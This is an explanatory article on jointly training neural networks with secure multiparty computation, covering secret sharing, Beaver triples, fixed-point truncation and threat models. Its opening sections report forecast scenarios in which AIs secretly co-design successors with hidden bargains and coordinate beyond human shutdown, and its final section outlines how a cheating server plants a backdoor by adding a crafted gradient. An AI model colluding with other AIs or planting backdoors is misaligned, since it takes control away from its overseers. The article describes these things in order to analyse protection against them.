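# Training a neural network by secure multiparty computation so that no single party controls it

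## The problem of building a model together without trusting one another

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and reveal only the agreed output. Textbook examples include sealed-bid auctions, elections and statistics on the records of rival hospitals. The function can also be the training of a neural network. The parties can keep the network's internal numbers split among themselves throughout training, so that no single party ever holds the network.

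Secure multiparty training is meant for parties who want to share a neural network but do not trust one another to train it. They may be companies, states or, in some of the literature, AI systems. Each may hold data that the others lack, none may be able to pay for the training run alone, or all may prefer a shared network to competing to build separate ones. But if one party runs the training, it can copy the network and use it without the others, alter it, or plant behavior in it that is hidden from them.

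Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a treaty organization through which states that don't fully trust one another would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The United States would join eight other founding members and have 52% of the votes. Each founder would hold a part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. This would guard against American defection, such as seizing the data centers once AGI exists. The draft treaty also calls for constraints that keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible" and would contract the development out to one or more companies. Unless the model is split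 from the first training step, the contractor has the whole network during training and can copy it, alter it or plant anything in it before it is encrypted.

Wei Dai's 2008 mailing-list post *trade or merge?* gave an early statement of the idea for AI systems. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, which requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which brings the lasting problem of managers who pursue their own ends. Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without this problem by creating a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and transferring all their information and assets to it. Each would need to verify the new AI only "during initial construction", which Dai thought much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal. They might need a trusted third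 party to check the rewriting, and Dai asked who could do this once only two groups were left.

In later forum threads, Dai and other contributors described the procedure in more detail. The two AIs bargain until they agree on a program, build a machine together while each checks that it really runs that program, then hand over their resources and shut down. When one contributor asked for a version precise enough to program, Dai proposed an imaginary construction service that takes a program from each player and builds one machine for every distinct program it receives. This makes the game precise by assuming an honest builder. The posts also assume that joint monitoring works, as Dai acknowledged. Dai's later post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* skips the procedure and discusses the consequences, including that an AI that humans can shut down could hardly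 merge with one they cannot.

More recent scenarios also involve a jointly designed successor, but the difficulties are different. In *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story and published in April 2025, American and Chinese AIs design a common replacement for themselves, Consensus-1, under the motto "trust, but verify." According to an appendix, such co-design is impossible today but will be easy once developers know how to give a superintelligent AI the goals they intend. The tricky part will be making sure that both sides carry out the replacement. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the design itself is less certain to work. Three AIs try to build a secret bargain into their successor's goals and remain "not entirely confident" that they succeeded.

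Dai wrote about checking source code, but a neural network's source code shows little about how it will behave. A short program produces the network by adjusting a great many numbers, and the network's behavior depends on those numbers. Watching such a system being built therefore means watching its training.

### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The adjustable numbers in the formula are its weights. Training starts from random weights and repeats the following steps many times. The program takes a small sample of the training data, called a batch. In the forward pass, it runs the batch through the network and computes the loss, a single number that measures the output's error. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the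 loss would change as each weight increases. The update then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

A network with a single weight w shows the arithmetic. Its output is w times its input, so if w is 3 and the input is 2, the output is 6. If the right answer is 10 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, which sets the size of the move, the new weight is 3 + 0.16 = 3.16, and the loss on the same example falls to about 13.5.

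The procedure stays short for a language model. Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, a guide from February 2026, fits everything needed to train and run a small one into 200 lines of Python and remarks that "Everything else is just efficiency." His program uses an update rule, Adam, that is slightly more elaborate than the one above. *Training and Results*, a tutorial on the same kind of model, sets it out. For each weight w with gradient g, Adam keeps two running averages and updates them at every step:

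m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Here m averages the recent gradients and v their squares, while β₁ and β₂ are constants just below 1 that fix how slowly the averages forget. Both averages start at zero and would be too small at first, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t here counts the steps taken. With m̂ and v̂ for the corrected values, η for the learning rate and ε for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight changes by

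w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

At the first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so the weight moves by almost exactly η however steep the slope is. In the example above, the weight would go from 3 to 3.01.

Adam's running averages are called the optimizer state. Adam keeps two for each weight, so the tutorial's model, with 4,192 weights, needs 8,384 additional numbers. These affect every later update during training, but the finished model doesn't use them to produce answers. A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the run at some step, must include the optimizer state as well as the weights for training to resume exactly where it stopped.

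Training also uses random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called the random seed, to set the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. *How a GPT Works Line by Line*, an annotated walk through Karpathy's program, notes that with the seed fixed at 42, two people on different computers get identical results. A suspicious party that has all the data can therefore check a small run by repeating it with the same seed. Whoever chooses the seed also has some influence, because they can try many seeds in private and propose the one they like best.

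### Splitting a number into shares

Weights, gradients and optimizer state are all numbers, and secret sharing splits a number among several holders so that a single piece, or share, gives no information about the number.

Additive sharing is the simplest version. Suppose three parties want to hold the number 7 between them, working modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. A dealer picks two shares at random, say 4 and 9, and then chooses 5 as the third, because 4 + 9 + 5 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7. The holders of the 4 and the 9 learn nothing by pooling their shares, because every secret from 0 to 10 fits those shares with exactly one value of the missing share, and all eleven values were equally likely. Recovering the number takes all three shares, so each party has a veto, and losing one share makes the secret unrecoverable.

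Parties can add two secrets without revealing either. Each party adds its own shares, and the totals are shares of the sum.

| | Party A | Party B | Party C | Sum modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Shares of 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Each party's own total | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Giving every party a veto is often too strict. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want any six of them, but no fewer, to be able to open a cabinet. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir replaces the locks with a polynomial. The threshold t is the largest number of parties who can pool their shares and still learn nothing about the secret, so t + 1 parties can reconstruct it. (Shamir writes k for t + 1.) The dealer draws a random polynomial of degree t, again modulo a prime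 number, whose value at zero is the secret, and gives party i the polynomial's value at i.

With t = 1 the polynomial is a straight line. To share 7 among three parties, the dealer might choose the line 7 + 3x. Its values at 1, 2 and 3, taken modulo 11, are 10, 2 and 5, and these are the shares. Any two parties can recover the line. For example, parties 1 and 2 can subtract 10 from 2 to get the slope, −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from 10 then gives 7, the value at zero. Party 2 alone knows only that the line has the value 2 at position 2. Exactly one such line exists for each possible secret, so the share doesn't make any secret more likely than another. In the same way, t shares of a polynomial of degree t reveal nothing about the secret, even to an opponent with unlimited computing power.

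Shamir recommended such schemes for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" because the threshold sets how large a majority can act and how large a minority can block. If six of Forethought's nine founders must agree, t is 5 and any four can block the others. A group of 2t + 1 parties can lose t shares and still recover the secret, while a thief with t shares learns nothing about it. The group can also switch to a new polynomial with the same secret, after which shares stolen earlier cannot be combined with the new ones to recover the secret.

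In Shamir's own application, company executives insert cards with their shares into a device, which rebuilds the company's signing key, signs a check and destroys the key. The whole key briefly exists in one place. That may be tolerable for a check, but training uses the weights at every step, so a machine that rebuilt them would hold the network for the entire run. The parties have to calculate on the shares themselves. Addition works as in the table, but multiplication is harder and requires them to exchange messages.

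Heilmann, Althaus and colleagues (2025), in *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks*, carried out such a calculation for a sum-product network, a model that represents a probability distribution through layers of weighted sums and products. Afterwards, each participant holds a share of every parameter, and the participants can use the model on private data without reassembling it from their shares. The privacy guarantee assumes that participants follow the protocol, but it holds even if up to half of them pool what they see. Heilmann and colleagues chose sum-product networks partly because they use much simpler operations than the neural networks behind language models.

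### The imaginary trustee

A protocol for jointly training a model needs a definition of what it protects. Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, explain that cryptographers do not simply list requirements such as privacy and correctness, because a list can miss something. In a sealed auction, for example, some encryption schemes let a bidder turn a rival's encrypted bid of $100 into an encrypted bid of $101 without learning the amount, which cheats the rival even though the bids stay secret.

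The standard definition of security compares the protocol with an imaginary world in which all parties give their inputs to an incorruptible trustee, called the ideal functionality. The trustee computes the agreed function and gives each party its output. A protocol is secure if, for every attacker on the real protocol, some attacker in the imaginary world can achieve essentially the same results, both in what the attacker learns and in what the honest parties receive. Canetti (2000), in *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, describes the aim as a protocol that is "just as good" as the idealized process. If half or more of the parties may be corrupt, the definition has to allow the corrupt parties to stop the computation early.

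For joint training, the trustee would collect each party's data, draw the random seed, run the agreed training program and keep the weights in a safe. A secure protocol instead splits the weights into shares held by different parties. It also provides part of what the forum posts on merging AIs assumed, since Dai's construction service is a trustee of this kind. But the trustee guarantees only that it will run the agreed program on the inputs it receives. Dai wanted each side to verify that the new AI would pursue the agreed goals, and a training program can run correctly and still produce a network that does not pursue them.

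### Three different wishes

Parties who say that no one should control the model may mean that nobody can read it, that nobody can alter it, or that nobody has planted anything in it.

Keeping data secret does not prevent a party from altering it. In the additive example, party C can replace its share of 5 with a 6. C learns nothing about the secret, but the three shares then add up to 8, and the other two parties cannot detect the change from their own shares. Protocols therefore need separate checks against alteration. Changes can also be detected without secrecy. For example, if the parties publish a finished model with a digital fingerprint of its weights, everyone can read the model and detect any later change to it.

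Even if no party can read or alter a model, it may still contain something that one party put there. Lindell and Pinkas note that in the imaginary world, where an incorruptible trustee does the computation, an attacker can only choose the corrupt parties' inputs. Canetti observes that no protocol can in general stop those parties from changing their inputs. In training, the inputs are the examples from which the network learns, so one party can contribute examples that teach a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a secret trigger is present. The trustee would train on these examples like any others, then keep the resulting model hidden from the parties who might want to inspect it.

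## Computing one training step on shares

A training step consists mostly of additions and multiplications, plus a few harder functions. The parties can compute all of these on shares and get shares of the result, so the weights never have to exist in one place. *SecureML* (Mohassel and Zhang, 2017) presented the first system that trained neural networks this way. The data owners split their data into shares for two servers, which also held the weights as shares until training ended. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for plaintext training, in which the machines see the real numbers.

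The easiest operations are local, meaning each party works on its own shares and sends nothing. Adding two secrets and multiplying a secret by a public number are both local. For example, if the parties hold shares of 7 and each triples its share, the new shares add up to 21. To add a public number to a secret, one party adds it to its share and the others do nothing.

### Multiplying two secrets

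Suppose parties A and B hold shares of x and y. The product xy then includes A's share of x times B's share of y, and neither party can compute that term alone. The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses shares of three numbers a, b and c, called a Beaver triple, where a and b are random, c = ab, and no party knows any of the three. An outside dealer can supply the triples, or the parties can generate them with a separate protocol. Triples don't depend on the data, so the parties can prepare many of them in advance, in a preprocessing phase. This shortens the online phase, which uses the real inputs.

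To multiply x by y, each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x and its share of b from its share of y. The parties publish the results, so everyone learns d = x − a and e = y − b. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

xy = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de

The parties hold shares of a, b and c, and d and e are now public, so each party can compute its share of the right-hand side locally. With x = 5, y = 7, a = 3, b = 2 and c = 6, the published values are d = 2 and e = 5, and the sum is 6 + 4 + 15 + 10 = 35. The table shows the same calculation on shares, modulo 100.

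| | Party A | Party B | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 62 | 43 | 5 |
| y | 18 | 89 | 7 |
| a | 40 | 63 | 3 |
| b | 71 | 31 | 2 |
| c | 25 | 81 | 6 |
| d = x − a (published) | 22 | 80 | 2 |
| e = y − b (published) | 47 | 58 | 5 |
| xy | 77 | 58 | 35 |

For the last row, party B computes 81 + 2 × 31 + 5 × 63 = 458, which is 58 modulo 100. Party A does the same with its own shares and also adds the public term de = 10, which only one party may add.

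Publishing d reveals nothing about the secret, because a was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so d is too. But a mask is safe for only one secret. If the same a covered both x₁ and x₂, the difference between the published values would be x₁ − x₂. To avoid this, *FuseFSS* (2026), a system that runs trained language models on shares, draws a new mask for every value. Mohassel and Zhang reuse a training example's mask whenever that example comes up again, which is harmless because the published value is the same every time.

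A neural network multiplies whole matrices, and the trick carries over. Tang, Wang and Annavaram (2026), in *LRD-MPC*, set out the procedure for any number of parties. The triple consists of random matrices A and B and their product C. The parties publish E = X − A and U = Y − B and compute shares of

XY = C + EB + AU + EU

Multiplying an m × n matrix by an n × o matrix takes m × n × o ordinary multiplications, but the parties publish only the m × n + n × o entries of E and U. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, that is a billion multiplications and two million published numbers. Each entry of X is used in 1,000 multiplications under the same mask. With a separate triple for every multiplication, the parties would publish two billion numbers. (The abstract of *LRD-MPC* gives the communication as m × n × o elements, which does not match the procedure in the paper.) The local arithmetic still grows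 with the number of multiplications, and in this procedure it is about three times the plaintext amount.

The parties can send all the entries of E and U in one round of messages. The number of rounds in a training step therefore depends on how many operations must run in sequence. Widening a layer makes the messages larger without adding rounds.

### Fractions and truncation

Shares are whole numbers, usually modulo 2⁶⁴ because computers handle that arithmetic quickly, but weights and gradients are mostly fractions. The parties therefore use fixed-point numbers, multiplying every value by 2ᶠ and rounding it to a whole number. With f = 16, a common choice, the smallest positive value they can represent is 1/65,536.

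In a decimal example with two places, 2.50 becomes 250 and 3.00 becomes 300. Their product is 75,000, which would stand for 750.00, so the parties have to drop the last two digits to get 750, which stands for 7.50. Without this step, called truncation, the numbers would exceed the modulus after a few multiplications.

Mohassel and Zhang found that each party can simply truncate its own share. For example, with a modulus of one million, parties A and B might hold the value 75,000 as the shares 612,345 and −537,345. Dropping the last two digits of each share leaves 6,123 and −5,373, which add up to 750, the correct result. Rounding can make the result wrong by one in the last place, which is usually harmless.

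Occasionally the result is far off. If party A's random share is 20,000, party B's is 55,000. Party B always reads its share as a negative number, so it treats this as −945,000, which is the same modulo one million. After truncation, the shares are 200 and −9,450, and their sum is −9,250. The error is 10,000, the modulus divided by 100. It occurs whenever party A's share is smaller than the product itself, which happens 7.5% of the time here. Large products therefore fail more often, and a larger modulus makes failures rarer. For a typical training run of a simple regression model, Mohassel and Zhang put the probability of any failure at about 1 in 4,000.

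Other systems avoid these failures by doing more computation. In *Adam in Private* (Attrapadung, Hamada and colleagues, 2021), the parties compute on shares whether the sum has wrapped around the modulus, then remove the excess without learning whether there was any. *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* (Keller and Sun, 2022) uses a truncation that rounds at random, so that 0.75 becomes 1 three times out of four and 0 otherwise. This is more efficient than rounding to the nearest number and is correct on average.

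### One complete update

These operations are enough to train a network with a single weight. Suppose the weight w is 3, the input x is 2 and the target y is 7. The loss is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)², so the gradient is (wx − y)x. The network outputs 6, which makes the error −1 and the gradient −2. With a learning rate of ¼, the new weight is 3 + ½ = 3.5, and the network then gives exactly 7. On shares, with two decimal places and a modulus of one million, the update looks like this:

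| Quantity | How the parties obtain it | Party A | Party B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | from the previous step | 412,880 | −412,580 | 3.00 |
| Input x | from the owner of the data | −87,150 | 87,350 | 2.00 |
| Target y | from the owner of the data | 230,400 | −229,700 | 7.00 |
| Output wx | triple, then truncation | 5,317 | −4,717 | 6.00 |
| Error wx − y | local subtraction | −225,083 | 224,983 | −1.00 |
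| Gradient (wx − y)x | triple, then truncation | 3,061 | −3,261 | −2.00 |
| Gradient × ¼ | local division | 765 | −815 | −0.50 |
| New weight | local subtraction | 412,115 | −411,765 | 3.50 |

Only the two multiplications require messages. Mohassel and Zhang choose the learning rate so that dividing it by the batch size gives a power of two. Multiplying by that number then only requires dropping a few more binary digits from each share.

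Larger networks repeat this pattern with matrices. In the forward pass, the parties multiply each layer's inputs by its weights. In the backward pass, they multiply the layer's errors by the same weights to find the previous layer's errors, and by the layer's inputs to find the gradient. Adam's running averages also stay in shares. The parties can update the average of the gradients locally because β₁ is public, but updating the average of the squared gradients requires another multiplication of secrets.

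### Comparisons, roots and exponentials

Between the matrix products, a network applies functions that are not sums or products. The simplest common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The parties can't apply it to their shares separately. If 40 and −43 are shares of −3, applying ReLU to each gives 40 and 0, which add up to 40 instead of 0. *TL++* (2026) points out that the backward pass has the same problem, because ReLU's slope also depends on the sign of the combined value.

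To find the sign, the parties convert their shares into shares of the number's binary digits, the first of which is 1 if the number is negative. This requires a logic circuit that adds the two shares digit by digit. Mohassel and Zhang use a garbled circuit, in which one party encrypts every gate and the other evaluates the circuit without learning the underlying values. The outcome of the comparison must also stay secret, so the parties can't run only the branch it selects. They compute both results, u and v, and combine them with the secret bit s as su + (1 − s)v.

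Several functions in a modern language model are harder still:

- Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials.
- GELU is a smooth version of ReLU.
- Layer normalization rescales a layer's values by dividing them by their standard deviation, which takes an inverse square root.
- Adam divides by the square root of a running average for every weight.

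Keller and Sun give rough estimates of the work each operation takes, using the multiplication of two secret whole numbers as the unit. An addition takes about a tenth of a unit, a comparison or a multiplication of fractions about 10 units, and a division, an exponential or an inverse square root about 100. Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026) report in *SecureRouter* that GELU and softmax take up over 77% of the time needed to run a trained language model on shares.

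A polynomial is an obvious substitute because it needs only additions and multiplications, but it grows without bound outside a limited interval. Mohassel and Zhang tried polynomials in place of the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, in a simple classifier for MNIST. Accuracy was 98.6% with the true function and 84.6% with a polynomial of degree 5, and it recovered to 98.5% only at degree 10. A function made of three straight segments, which takes two comparisons to compute, also reached 98.6%. Mohassel and Zhang also replaced the exponentials in softmax with ReLU, but Keller and Sun later found that this hurt accuracy too much to justify the savings.

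Keller and Sun's own method for exponentials splits the exponent into an integer and a fraction. To compute 2^5.3, for example, the parties multiply 2⁵ by 2^0.3. The binary digits of 5 are 101, so 2⁵ is 2⁴ × 2¹, and the product includes a factor only where the secret digit is 1. A polynomial approximates 2^0.3 accurately enough, since the fractional part always lies between 0 and 1. Keller and Sun also move the small constant ε in Adam under the square root, so the step becomes m̂ / √(v̂ + ε), which takes one inverse square root and no division. Their MNIST network reached 99.2% accuracy, within 0.2 percentage points of plaintext training.

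*QUOTIENT* (2019) includes a new optimizer for fixed-point numbers, based on a variant of Adam. Attrapadung and colleagues compute both softmax and Adam without simplifying them, by scaling each secret into a range where a short series is accurate. On a small MNIST network, they matched the accuracy of plaintext training.

### Fine-tuning a language model on shares

All of these training runs used small image classifiers. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first protocol to fine-tune a pretrained language model with the whole backward pass computed on shares. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task.

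Two parties take part. The data owner has labeled examples, and the model owner has an adapter, a small set of additional weights. The base model, RoBERTa-large, is public. Where the base model multiplies a layer's values h by a public matrix W, the adapter adds a second term:

hW + hAB

Here A has only four columns and B has only four rows. Xie and colleagues attach them to two matrices in each of the last eight blocks of the network, which adds about 131,000 secret weights to a model with roughly 355 million public ones.

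Because the base weights are not secret, the task is much easier than training a secret model from scratch. The data owner can run the earlier blocks alone, in plaintext, because they contain no secret weights. In the last eight blocks, each party can multiply its shares by W locally. If the base weights were secret too, each of these products would need a triple. The protocol ends by giving the finished adapter to the model owner. A group that wanted nobody to hold the result would have to skip this step and run the model on shares afterwards.

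Within those limits, the parties compute the whole training step (the forward pass, the loss, the backward pass and the Adam update) on shares, without opening any value that depends on the adapter. Earlier protocols opened some intermediate results to the data owner, and these were enough to copy the adapter.

#### Keeping the functions accurate

The functions in existing systems work well on the values that occur when a finished model answers questions, but training produces much larger and much smaller values. For instance, the standard inverse square root is accurate between about 0.1 and 100, while almost all of Adam's averages of squared gradients are below 0.1 and some variances in layer normalization are above 100. An inaccurate result in a finished model spoils one prediction, but during training it enters the optimizer state and distorts all later updates.

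Xie and colleagues therefore use polynomials only on small intervals. GELU is nearly identical to ReLU for inputs above 4 or below −4, so they use ReLU there and a polynomial of degree 7 in between. For the exponential in softmax, they divide the input by 128, apply a short polynomial and square the result seven times, which undoes the division.

For the inverse square root, they write each number as u × 2ᵉ, with u between ½ and 1. The number 12 is 0.75 × 2⁴, for example. The parties find e by comparing the secret with a ladder of public powers of two. They then make a first guess g at 1/√u and improve it twice with Newton's method:

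g ← ½ g(3 − ug²)

If the first guess for u = 0.75 is 1.13, the next two are 1.1539 and 1.1547. Dividing by 2² gives 0.2887, which is 1/√12. The parties compute this without learning u or e. When Xie and colleagues restored the standard functions, the relative error of the gradient rose from 0.5% to 8 × 10⁸.

Fixed-point arithmetic also rounds very small numbers to zero. On one task, 91% of Adam's averages of squared gradients were too small to represent. Xie and colleagues multiply the gradients by 2¹³ before the Adam update, which makes these averages 2²⁶ times larger. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, so the factor of 2¹³ cancels and the update stays the same.

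#### Skipping damaged steps

The parties in VeilTune truncate their shares locally, as in SecureML. For a product x, the probability of a failure is approximately

|x| × 2²ᶠ / 2⁶³

With f = 16, this equals |x| / 2³¹, or about one in two billion for a product of 1. But a training step truncates millions of values, and some of them are large. Layer normalization squares values of up to about 1,500, and for a product of that size the probability is about one in a thousand. (Xie and colleagues divide these values by four before squaring them, which makes failures 16 times rarer.)

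A failure shifts a value by about 2³², so a damaged step is easy to recognize. Its gradient typically has entries around ten million, whereas normal entries are about 1 or smaller. The parties compare every entry with 10 and combine the results into one secret bit o, which is 1 if the whole gradient looks normal. For each adapter weight and each of Adam's averages, they then replace the old value z with

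z + o(z′ − z)

where z′ is the value after the update. If o is 0, nothing changes. The parties never open o, so neither learns which steps had an effect. Over the 1,650 steps of twelve runs, the largest entry was below 1 in 1,037 steps and above one million in 532, so the exact cutoff hardly matters.

Xie and colleagues tested the system on four tasks with 16 training examples per category: judging whether film reviews (SST-2) and Yelp reviews are positive, sorting news articles by topic (AG News), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The accuracies are averages over three runs.

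| Task | Average input length (tokens) | Steps skipped | Accuracy, plaintext | Accuracy, on shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17 | about 10% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| AG News | 56 | about 40% | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| RTE | 68 | about 40% | 66.5% | 65.0% |
| Yelp | 100 | about 50% | 92.0% | 90.3% |

Skipping damaged steps is essential. In one RTE run, 38 steps were damaged. The adapter reached 65.7% accuracy when Xie and colleagues skipped those steps and 52.7% when they applied them, which is little better than guessing between two answers.

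They attribute the remaining gap to the skipped steps. But they found that leaving the same steps out of plaintext training changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points on every task, which is too little to explain the 1.7-point gap on Yelp. That gap may be partly chance, since the Yelp results varied by about as much between runs.

Skipped steps are a bigger concern for larger training runs. The fraction skipped grows with the length of the text, because longer inputs involve more products that can fail. If failures are independent and half of the steps succeed at 100 tokens, only about one in a thousand would succeed at 1,000 tokens. Training on long documents would then require a larger modulus or exact truncation, both of which add communication.

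### Other ways to multiply

Beaver triples work for any number of parties, and an attacker needs every party's shares to read a secret. Other methods reduce the messages or the preprocessing, but often protect less well against parties that pool their shares.

Replicated sharing, a popular choice for three parties, splits each secret x into x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and gives each party two of the three pieces. The product of two secrets x and y is then the sum of nine terms such as x₁y₂. The party that holds the first and second pieces can compute x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ alone, and the other two parties can compute the remaining six terms in the same way. Each party masks its total and sends it to one neighbor, so that everyone again holds two pieces of the result. The parties need no triples, but any two of them can reconstruct every secret, while one alone learns nothing. Attrapadung and colleagues train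 their networks under the same condition, so any two of their three parties can read the model.

For larger groups, the parties can use Shamir's polynomials. If each party multiplies its share of x by its share of y, the results lie on a polynomial whose value at zero is xy. Its degree is 2t instead of t, so reconstructing the product takes 2t + 1 parties. To reduce the degree to t, the parties add a secret-shared random number, let one party reconstruct the masked product and distribute new shares of it, and then subtract the random number. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* that most secure protocols for neural networks support at most four parties. Their protocol supports more and packs several secrets into each polynomial to reduce communication, but they tested it on running trained networks, not on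 training them.

Function secret sharing splits a function, rather than a number, among the parties, and is especially useful for comparisons. Suppose two parties want to check whether a secret x, modulo 100, is less than 50. In preprocessing, a dealer picks a random r, writes a table of the 100 answers shifted by r places, and splits every answer into two shares, one for each party. The parties also hold shares of r, so they can publish x + r. Each party looks up that position in its own table and finds its share of the answer. A table for 64-bit numbers would be far too long, so function secret sharing compresses each party's table into a short key. The parties publish only one masked number per comparison, but they need fresh keys every time. In *FuseFSS*, as in many such systems, the preprocessing relies on a dealer.

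With threshold homomorphic encryption, the parties encrypt the model instead of splitting it into shares. Homomorphic encryption lets them add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the threshold version, everyone has the public key for encrypting, but the secret key exists only as pieces held by different parties. *POSEIDON* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to train networks among any number of parties, such as a group of hospitals.

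Each party in POSEIDON keeps its own data locally, in plaintext. It receives the encrypted weights, computes an encrypted gradient from its data, and sends that gradient to be added to the other parties' gradients. One party then updates the encrypted weights. This party also chooses the starting weights, so it knows the model before the first step. The parties replace functions such as ReLU and softmax with approximations. A ciphertext supports only a limited number of successive multiplications before all the parties have to refresh it together.

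Nobody can decrypt the trained model unless every party takes part. The parties never need to decrypt it, because they can run it on encrypted questions and jointly re-encrypt each answer so that only the person who asked can read it. Even if all but one of the parties pool what they have seen, they learn neither the weights nor the last party's data, as long as they follow the protocol. But each party can block use of the model by withholding its piece of the key.

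## Parties that follow the protocol and parties that cheat

POSEIDON hides the weights only from parties that follow the protocol. Such a party, called honest-but-curious or semi-honest, sends every message correctly but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false values, changing its shares or waiting for the others' messages before choosing its own.

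In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) added a type in between. A covert party is willing to cheat, but only if the others are unlikely to notice. A protocol for covert parties guarantees that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor. In Aumann and Lindell's two-party protocol, one party prepares several garbled circuits, and the other opens all but one at random to check them before using the last. With a similar precaution for the inputs, the deterrence factor is ½ for three circuits and about 0.9 for ten. A party that cheats ten times against independent checks with a factor of ½ has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping notice.

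### How many parties are corrupt

A corrupt party is one that an attacker controls, whether the attacker only watches or also cheats. In the honest-majority setting, fewer than half of the parties are corrupt. Protocols for a dishonest majority tolerate more corrupt parties, often all but one. Two-party protocols, such as SecureML and VeilTune, always fall in the dishonest-majority setting, because one corrupt party is already half of the total.

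| Setting | What a protocol for three servers withstands | Needs a hardness assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest majority, honest-but-curious | One curious server | No |
| Dishonest majority, honest-but-curious | Two curious servers that pool what they see | Yes |
| Honest majority, malicious | One cheating server | No |
| Dishonest majority, malicious | Two cheating servers that work together | Yes |

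A hardness assumption is the unproven belief that some computation, such as decrypting a message without the key, would take far too long. Security is called computational if it depends on such an assumption, and unconditional if it holds even against unlimited computing power, as it does for Shamir's shares. If a majority of the parties are honest and every pair has a private channel, they can compute any function with unconditional security.

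Two parties cannot even multiply two secret bits this way. Suppose A and B both hold a 0 and have unlimited computing power. The product is 0 whatever A's bit is, so B must not learn that bit. A must therefore send only messages that it could also have sent if it held a 1. The same is true of B, so the same conversation could take place if both bits were 1. If A held a 1, it could then see this conversation whether B held a 0 or a 1, so it could not tell whether the product was 0 or 1. With a third party and private channels, no party sees the whole conversation, so this argument no longer applies.

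Private channels over the internet normally use encryption, which reintroduces a hardness assumption. To avoid that assumption, the parties would need physically protected lines or previously exchanged secret keys as long as their messages.

The threshold can determine whether the protocol must handle a dishonest majority. Under Forethought's six-of-nine rule, the model must stay secret from any five founders. Five is a majority of nine, so training under this rule requires a dishonest-majority protocol and a hardness assumption. A protocol with unconditional security could keep the model secret from at most four founders.

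In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data*, Yuca, Internò and colleagues (2026) had three servers average updates to a traffic-sign classifier in all four settings. The averaging took 19 minutes in the weakest setting and 104 minutes in the strongest.

### The argument from reputation

Because security against malicious parties takes more computation and communication, many training systems protect only against honest-but-curious ones. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual justification. If a party tampered with the training, it would spoil the model, the others would notice the poor accuracy on test data, and the cheater's reputation would suffer. According to this argument, established companies would not take that risk.

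Aumann and Lindell made a similar argument about covert parties, saying that companies and institutions often cannot tolerate the embarrassment of being caught, though they may weigh the risk against the gain. But their protocols contain checks that detect cheating. A protocol for honest-but-curious parties has no such checks, so the argument applies only if tampering visibly damages the model, the other parties can tell who did it, and the culprit values its reputation more than influence over the model.

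### Errors that a cheater adds blindly

*Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation* (Genkin, Ishai and colleagues, 2014) showed that in several simple protocols for honest-but-curious parties, any cheating amounts to adding errors to the values in the computation. Party C's altered share in the first section introduced an error of this kind. The cheater chooses the size of the error but knows neither the old value nor the new one.

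Blind errors can still have large effects. For instance, the outcome of a comparison is a single secret bit, and adding 1 to it modulo 2 reverses it, whatever its value.

Jagielski and colleagues used such errors to attack training, with a method they call parameter transfer. In their setting, clients split their data into shares for a group of servers, and one server cheats. It cannot read the data or the weights, and it cannot alter the training examples. To plant a backdoor, it first trains its own model on similar data and computes a gradient that would teach that model the backdoor. It then adds this fixed gradient to the ones that the servers compute together, which moves the joint model toward the backdoor.

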